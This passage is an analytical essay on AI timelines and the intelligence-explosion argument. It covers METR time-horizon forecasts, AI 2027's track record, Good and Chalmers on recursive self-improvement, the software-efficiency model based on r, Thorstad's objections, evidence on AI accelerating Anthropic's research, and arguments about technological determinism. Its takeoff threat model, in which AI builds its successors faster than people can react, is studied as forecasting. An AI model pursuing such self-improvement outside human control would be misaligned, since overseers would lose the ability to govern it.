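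The November revision hardly used the time horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the report. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

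There is reason to distrust a model that gave the actual outcome odds of less than one in 25, and Lifland and colleagues look for what went wrong with it. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, such as from employees' reported productivity gains and from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. These mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement would be more reassuring if they were independent, but several start from one company's recent surge. If that surge fades, the dates based on it will all be too early.

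### How the scenario has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they published each one with its result.

The misses were in both directions. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85 percent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions held up well, including that coding agents would become useful while general personal assistants struggled to find users.

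Progress on METR's 80 percent horizon is hard to compare with the forecast because the forecasters published a chart with an error in it. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace of the curve on the chart, but at 104 percent of the pace of a typical curve from the model that was supposed to have produced it. In the thread that tdo started, a commenter had read about four hours for the end of 2025 off the chart and taken GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against accelerating growth. That was a fair reading of the chart, but GPT-5's result was weaker evidence against the model.

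If events continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power to slow. By July 2026, fuller data had raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent, which by the same simple arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. If METR's estimate in the November report is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is the most important measure for a takeoff, and also the hardest for outsiders to check.

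That is an impressive record for a story written in early 2025, but it covers roughly a year and a half of fairly ordinary progress. The scenario's boldest predictions are all about 2027.

### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

The sharpest challenge to these charts came a day after METR's November update, when Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that the leading 80 percent horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. He calculated that this was 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he matched each company's model with its own estimated horizon, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both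 companies.

Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, and one reply is that the index may be a poor basis for this. That could explain some of the gap, but the estimates would have to be off by a factor of dozens to explain all of it.

Another reply is that Anthropic, which has published no comparable data, may be far ahead. But a 33-fold increase takes about 22 months at one doubling every 131 days, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic leads its rivals by that much.

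The most interesting reply is that some requests at a real company need information or permissions the AI doesn't have, so it will fail at them however short they are. If 15 percent of requests are impossible in this way, the AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, this cuts the measured 80 percent horizon to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no 80 percent horizon exists. METR's lack of context matters too. A job that takes a newcomer two hours may take an OpenAI engineer 20 minutes, and the same achievement by the AI counts as a much shorter task when the engineer's time is the measure.

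These replies show that an agent can have a short horizon inside a company and a long one on METR's test. They don't justify reading METR's 40 hours as a week of ordinary employment. METR has always warned against that reading, and found in follow-up work that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

The forecast dates, though, depend less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. If real work trails METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33 and both double every 131 days, the forecasts come true 22 months late. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If it keeps widening, the delay will be much longer than 22 months. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it is, but companies could settle the question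 fairly soon by publishing the same figures every quarter.

### Forecasts that were too slow

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts predicted slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for events those leaders expected in six would have done well.

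This is a good reason to be suspicious of slow forecasts, but a weak reason to adopt the company leaders' dates. Correctly predicting test scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting how long the last and least measurable jobs will take, and nobody has a track record of doing the latter.

### What would have to continue

METR rightly presents its curve as a trend. The conditions behind it include growth in computing power, progress in reinforcement learning and the companies' decision to aim so much reinforcement learning at coding, but none of these appears in the formula. The AI Futures forecasters are more explicit about such conditions. Their later model includes slower growth in computing power and staff, and readers can change those inputs to see how the forecast date changes.

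As with solar panels, the forecasts needed only a rate, and they have worked fairly well over short periods. But the biggest change in the rate came with reasoning models, a new idea whose arrival nobody could have predicted from the earlier data points. Popper's objection applies if getting from checkable tasks to good research judgment takes another new idea as important as that one, and we can't tell from METR's software tasks whether it will.

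Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they go on to argue for a pause. In the terms used for Altman and Vinge, they make the default claim and attach a date to it, but they think the unstoppable claim is false.

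## Good's intelligence explosion: a mechanism instead of a trend

A superhuman AI researcher would matter more than most milestones because it could work on its own successor. The British statistician Irving John Good built an argument on this idea long before there was a trend in AI progress to extrapolate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

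Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and he thought that building one would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both. The date was wrong, and developers built today's AI with little help from brain science. Neither mistake counts against his main argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine existed. Nobody has been able to test that argument, because no such machine has been built.

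### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
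2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

He was generous with time. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades.

For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise holds because engineers can usually improve a method once it works. If they reach human level by training a system, for example, they can improve the training. Chalmers noted that some methods can't be improved this way, such as having children, which produces human-level intelligence but which parents can't refine to produce geniuses.

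The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. Suppose each system designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers recognized that the thesis was the weakest point, but replied that it only has to hold for one kind of system over enough generations, perhaps a hundred.

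Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that can be used to create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities will explode with it only if they are correlated with it. Chalmers found such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. It may also be weak for research judgment, since METR found recent models much worse at that than at coding.

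A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because if anything that might stop a takeoff counted as a defeater, the argument would conclude only that a takeoff will happen unless something stops it, which is nearly trivial. If designing better systems turns out to be too hard for AI+, that difficulty is not a defeater, and the argument fails.

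Both arguments are therefore conditional predictions, even though Good wrote "unquestionably". Chalmers wrote that nothing within the theory of AI could rule out a decision to prevent such research. His argument supports the default claim but not the unstoppable one. He left open whether limited resources are a defeater or a sign that the capacity was never there. The distinction matters because a shortage of chips is now the most widely discussed obstacle to a takeoff.

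### How quickly research pays off

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defended a version of the argument that concerns only software and depends on a number, r, that researchers can try to estimate. Software efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to get the same ability, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If S is efficiency and R is cumulative research, then S is proportional to R^r.

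To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now let the software do the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do the work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, that is 0.89, so the doublings come faster and faster, and the endless series ends after about nine times the first interval. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

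| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 | no end |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | no end |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | no end |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, close to the 10 percent that *AI 2027* assumed for time horizons. Older versions assumed much faster acceleration. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AIs doing the research that doubles computing speed. The first doubling took them two years, the next one year and the third six months, because each doubling of speed halved the time the same work took. As Chalmers explains, such a series ends after four years. It assumes that no doubling takes more work than the last, which amounts to an infinite r.

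As with the earlier hyperbolas, real software can't become infinitely efficient. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore accounts for how far software is from its limits and how much progress speeds up at first when AI takes over research. These factors can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. Suppose efficiency is improving tenfold a year, which means doubling every 110 days, and automated researchers immediately make progress ten times faster. The first doubling then takes 11 days. A thousandfold gain takes about ten weeks if r is 1.2 and about nine months if r is 0.8, compared with three years at the old pace. Progress slows down throughout the nine months but stays faster than the old pace.

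### What is r?

Estimates of r are very uncertain and range from below 1 to above it, according to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter. Some come from older problems with long public records, and the result depends on the statistical method as well as the data. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Davidson and a co-author, gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. When the co-author presented the paper online, a commenter pointed out that the median estimate in the paper's source was 1.08. The co-author replied that he had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same source, one he trusted more. The endless series takes about five times as long as its first interval if r is 1.51, and about 21 times as long if r is 1.08.

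The review gives two reasons to revise the estimates of r, one upward and one downward. Estimates for language models assumed that software efficiency improved threefold a year, but the review's author now thinks tenfold is closer, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. For the same research effort, this change roughly doubles r, because a tenfold gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one.

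But much of that progress may have needed bigger computers as well as better ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If that trend held up to the scale of recent frontier models, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold. If this is right, developers got most of the improvement by scaling up a couple of ideas, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make much less progress than past values of r imply.

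That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the reviewer reasonably calls it heroic. It also applies less clearly to better training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. The reviewer leans against an explosion but still gives perhaps a 15 percent chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research.

### Thorstad's objections

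In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these growth assumptions lack support. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown they will then improve at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He argues that the claim of such sustained growth is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence.

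He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He adds that the difficulty lies in what is left to discover, so better researchers do not remove it.

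Eth and Davidson's model already includes this effect. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, and progress still accelerates because the number of researchers doubles. The disagreement is over how quickly research gets harder, and evidence from drug research can't settle that for software. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and that this had stayed roughly constant since early 2025. If that continued, r would keep rising. But the estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and speculative judgments by an AI, and METR was surprised that the amount of work hadn't risen.

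Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supported proportionality by observing that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Turing's machines also probably could not design anything themselves. The example does not justify concluding that proportionality would hold for dozens of generations of AI.

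He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistors per chip rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating at chess and Go. But that comparison depends on the scale. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The r model avoids part of this problem because efficiency has a definite unit, but it leaves open what a thousandfold gain in efficiency would allow an AI to do.

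*Rebooting the singularity* replies to critics like Thorstad by distinguishing strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. Davidson and his co-author think the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying. This seems right but incomplete. A burst that ends after a thousandfold gain would refute the idea of endless acceleration, but it could still leave governments with only months to react. Thorstad could fairly ask, though, for evidence that even a thousandfold gain is possible.

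### Identical copies and scarce experiments

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* doubted this because copies of one model would share the same blind spots, just as a software company staffed entirely by copies of one excellent engineer would suffer from groupthink. The co-author replied that copies can learn different things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to choose from weaker and weaker candidates.

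Research also needs experiments, which can be a bottleneck. Suppose that doubling efficiency makes research 2^a times as fast, where a is 1 if there are no bottlenecks. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. If a is one half, r has to exceed 2. An r of 1.2 would be enough for acceleration if a were 1, but with a at one half, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last and progress would slow down.

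Nobody knows the value of a. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, which keeps a close to 1 if small experiments are enough. But an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 observed that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, and the companies' largest experiments can't use much less computing power as long as they have to match the size of the largest models. In METR's tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup wasted computing power.

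Thorstad adds that any step nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole process can go, just as work that still needs people would limit economic output. So the share of research that AI can take over matters as much as how well it does that work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the work they lead, so the actual speed-up could be larger.

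Code output is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. When METR let agents work by themselves on the speedrun in July, the agents did better than people only at small budgets. The best agents fell behind once spending passed about $3,000, and two older models made no real progress.

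METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured results instead. After eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

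Outsiders can't check that share. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a doubling is close to the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

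### Other explanations for the speed-up

Something other than AI research might have caused most of the acceleration. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic was getting the same jump from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly suggests that an earlier speed-up came from developers rapidly raising spending on reinforcement learning towards the level of pretraining. The boost would end once spending reached that level, having moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a one-off increase in computing power as a possible cause. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may simply have been about five times larger.

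METR said it was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. That counts against Todd's explanation as a full account but doesn't exclude a late gain from reinforcement learning. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that this fitted quite well, with progress afterwards 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay also noticed that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as an important cause, and that another favored a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic had redacted.

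In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited one Gemini model's unusually good score to more computing power and organizational investment. So a company can automate most of its coding without getting noticeably faster at improving its models. But on November 29, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have meant only that AI helps to build new models, which is compatible with a steady rise in the index. A measured trend is better evidence than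 a remark in an interview, though the measurement could have missed a very recent change.

### A faster pace or a rising one

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, that would not show that the pace will keep rising. A company that permanently does research twice as fast gets steeper exponential growth, but an explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The dispute is over whether the acceleration will compound. With r at 1.2 and software doing all the research, efficiency has to rise 64-fold before the pace of progress doubles, which takes almost a year and a half starting from a tenfold improvement a year.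 Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled in less time than that, with Claude leading only about a quarter of the work. If AI was the main cause, most of the effect so far has probably come from Claude taking over more tasks, which can happen only once for each task. Further increases in Claude's share of the work could still have a very large effect if that share gets close to 100 percent.

The cost of running so many AI researchers may slow this down. dprkay reports that by mid-August, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers were each using at least $7,500 of output a day at list price, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending can't double many more times before it becomes unaffordable, unless the models get much cheaper to run.

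A few more quarters of data from Anthropic should help distinguish a one-time gain, which fades, from a self-reinforcing one, as they would with OpenAI's loss curve. A single straight line at the new slope would suggest a lasting speed-up without an explosion.

### Does a mechanism escape Popper?

Good's argument doesn't depend on a law of history. Put in terms of r, it has the conditional form that Popper required of a law: whenever software does the research on its own successors and r is greater than 1/a, progress accelerates. A century in which nobody built such software wouldn't contradict it. The model resembles Popper's example of planets drifting towards the sun because of a thin gas, since in both cases the trend depends on particular conditions. Anyone who uses the model to forecast an acceleration needs independent evidence that software will do this research and that r will be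 greater than 1/a.

Popper's argument about future knowledge applies again to the value of r, which depends on how many improvements to AI software remain and how hard they are to find. Nobody can list those improvements before somebody has found them. Past values of r come from people improving software over years or decades. Forecasting an explosion from them means assuming they hold through a thousandfold gain made in months by AI instead of people. Forecasters have successfully extended rates of progress before, as with solar panels, but they had watched the same process for decades, and AI has barely begun to improve AI software.

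This uncertainty also weakens confident skepticism, such as Thorstad's claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. To be that sure, he would need to know that few useful ideas are left to find, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. A forecaster can still assign probabilities to different values of r and a. The newsletter review's 15 percent is a reasonable attempt, though it is the reviewer's personal guess rather than a calculation.

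Good's argument therefore does well on some of the five questions and poorly on others. Its mechanism is a law, but the most important number in it comes from a trend. Its conditions, including Chalmers's defeaters and the supply of chips, are unusually explicit. It requires predicting only a rate, but that rate depends on discoveries whose content is unknown. It hasn't been tested out of sample, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI.

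The mechanism also leaves people with choices. A company decides how many of its chips go to automated research and how many to serving customers, and a government can limit both. In September 2026 Amodei named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. That call would make little sense if he thought nobody could control the process.

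## Technological determinism: competition, repeated invention and technologies held back

Many people doubt that a company makes much difference by slowing its own research, because they expect a rival to do the same work a little later. Their doubt is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, drives social change, or both. Scholars mostly use the term as an accusation, but there are good arguments for parts of the view.

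### A fixed order of inventions

The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the view its classic defense in *Do Machines Make History?*. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists, and asked whether machines have to arrive in a particular order. He believed that they do, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, no society could reach the steam-mill without first having the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first having electricity.

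He offered three pieces of evidence, which he admitted fell well short of proof. First, inventors often hit on the same thing independently. Second, most advances look small in retrospect, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists could say in general terms what technology would be capable of in 25 or even 50 years, though they couldn't give a timetable of discoveries.

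Heilbroner's explanation was that people can't build what nobody yet understands, or what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large, accurate iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder until the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who bored cannon, made cylinders for them. Other industries also have to supply matching parts, which takes specialized firms and a large stock of capital.

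These constraints show that some inventions can't come before others, but not that the later ones must follow. Large neural networks, for example, needed cheap parallel computing, which researchers first got from graphics chips designed for video games. If fewer people had bought games, these networks might have come years later.

Heilbroner made much the same concession. His sequence applied only to societies that wanted to develop production technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but it did not catch on in either country because there was little government or market interest. It succeeded in America, where the government paid for it and labor was expensive. He also limited determinism to a period of history when capitalism and science had unleashed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected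 the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. His argument is a version of the default claim, since people could end the condition he described.

The order may also be looser than he thought. *No True Scotland*, an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects examples of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and argues that there are more possible paths than people naively assume. In one well-known example, craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have built carts. Maas considers whether such cases still matter in the modern era. They probably matter less, since engineers everywhere now read the same papers and buy the same parts.

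### What determinists mean

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted Heilbroner's article in a volume that also contained an attempt by the political scientist Bruce Bimber to sort out the term. Lamey (1997), in *Tegnologiese determinisme*, summarizes Bimber's three meanings:

- *Normative*: technology escapes control because people let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical debate.
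- *Nomological*: given the laws of nature and the present state of technology, society can take only one path, whatever its culture.
- *Unintended consequences*: technology has effects that nobody planned and nobody can control.

Bimber thought that only the nomological version should be called technological determinism, because such a theory had to hold that physical laws, not human will, determine history through technology. The normative version is about a culture's values, which could change. The unintended consequences version describes a world that is closer to the opposite of a determined one.

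Talk about AI often switches between these meanings. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives an older example, the economist Lester Thurow's description of technological change as a "tectonic force" that people must obey and can never master. His language is nomological, but such statements usually rest on facts about what companies and voters happen to want.

Bimber also treated Heilbroner as the best-known nomological determinist. Lamey has good reason to find this odd, since Heilbroner's article is full of qualifications and endorses a "soft determinism" about the social effects of machines.

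In the same volume, the historian Thomas Hughes proposed technological momentum as an alternative. He argued that society has more influence on a technological system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows larger and more complex. On this view, the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI make it harder each year to redirect the technology, though not impossible.

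### Selection by competition

None of Bimber's meanings quite covers the case in which everyone dislikes where a technology is going but nobody can safely stop. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a theory of this case, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Individuals and governments may want different things, but military and economic competition rewards those that adopt useful technology. The others copy them, fall behind or lose their independence.

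A simple model shows why preferences may not matter. Suppose that states using a new technology gain power faster than states that reject it, so that the ratio of the adopters' power to everyone else's grows by a fraction s each year. Adopters that start with 1 percent of all power will have half of it after 232 years if s is 2 percent, or after 48 years if s is 10 percent, regardless of how many other states disapprove.

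In practice, imitation is much faster than this. American steam warships arrived in Japan in 1853, after its rulers had severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. Within about twenty years the country had a new government, a railway and a conscript army. Japan did not have to be conquered to change, because its leaders could see what was happening to China.

Dafoe's theory also explains why historians and determinists often misunderstand each other. A historian who studies one factory or laboratory finds people arguing, choosing and changing their minds. But over centuries and across continents, competition may remove most of the choices that put the people who made them at a disadvantage.

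The argument from competition is the strongest form of determinism, and it doesn't require anyone to want superintelligence. Competition rewards each step, such as a better coding agent or a faster way to find software flaws, even if the last step is a disaster for everyone. But this works only if somebody adopts the technology, it benefits whoever adopts it, and the others can't restrain them. It also takes far longer for competitors to be defeated and replaced than a takeoff would take. Over a few years, competition can influence leaders only through what they expect their rivals to do, and better information can change those expectations.

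Military competition over AI is also less intense than the phrase "arms race" suggests. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. He describes armed forces as competing to adopt the technology rather than to outspend each other. He still thinks military incentives make a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

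### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This goes further than Dafoe's claim in one respect and less far in another.

The condition is about research in general, not research on any particular technology. If governments banned work on superintelligence but scientists carried on with everything else, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that somebody would eventually build superintelligence. Bostrom argues that other research keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop. Better instruments and deeper understanding may open an indirect route to it, or reduce the remaining work until a tiny effort is enough.

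In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg says the conjecture denies that the path of technology matters in the long run. He notes that it can't be strictly true of every machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple ones that nobody will ever build. He considers this objection uninteresting because the conjecture is about important capabilities. Leonardo da Vinci's idea of flying with an airscrew, for example, took a few centuries to become the helicopter.

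The conjecture is hard to use in an argument about AI policy because it puts no limit on how long completion takes. A ban that held for 300 years would be consistent with it. Sandberg writes that if some possible technologies could end civilization, that is a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

### What repeated invention shows

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary elements, somebody will combine them.

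In 1961 Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, went further and argued that repeated discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers drop a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested thinking about these numbers by imagining a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The chance that exactly k people reach for a given apple is close to e^(−1)/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

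| People reaching for the same apple | Apples out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The fit is good except for discoveries with many claimants. But the top row is awkward for a determinist, because more than a third of the apples stay unpicked. So the record of repeated invention looks much as it would if researchers had missed a large share of the discoveries within their reach. Nobody has a list of missed discoveries to check this against, and people may make those discoveries later. Still, a long list of double discoveries doesn't imply that every possible discovery gets made promptly.

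Counting rules also inflate the lists. Ogburn and Thomas counted the steamboat as one invention with five claimants, though the boats differed a good deal. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such entries put different inventions under one name. Thomas Kuhn examined twelve people who share the credit for the conservation of energy and found that few of them had said the same thing.

Many of the claimants had also read the same books and used the same instruments. This is consistent with Ogburn and Thomas's view that shared knowledge caused repeated invention, but it means that repeated invention depends on knowledge circulating, which governments can interfere with. Sandberg reports that American secrecy orders on patents reduced follow-on invention, even after officials had lifted the orders.

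Repeated invention still shows that no single inventor is necessary once the parts exist. If the Google team that published the transformer in 2017 had never met, other researchers would probably have found something similar within a few years. But Bell and Gray could build telephones with a few assistants and modest backing, while training a frontier model requires the consent of people who control billions of dollars. The fact that many researchers could do the work therefore doesn't show that a society will inevitably fund it.

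### Four technologies that people slowed or gave up

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. Four of the better-known cases differ enough from one another to test the determinist's argument.

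*Nuclear weapons.* In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, "unless we are successful". There were four at the time, and there are nine now. Sweden and Switzerland looked into building a bomb and gave up the idea, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did inspections, alliances and controls on uranium and plutonium. Sandberg thinks that political pressure did more than the law. The restraint has lasted about sixty years, with a few failures, but it only limited how many states had the bomb. Nobody stopped the first state from building one, or the United States and the Soviet Union from accumulating tens of thousands.

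*Supersonic airliners.* Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes in the 1960s. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's rival design in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. Fuel prices then rose sharply. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, and a start-up had already flown a small supersonic test plane. The pause has lasted decades mainly because the planes lost money, and it may now be ending.

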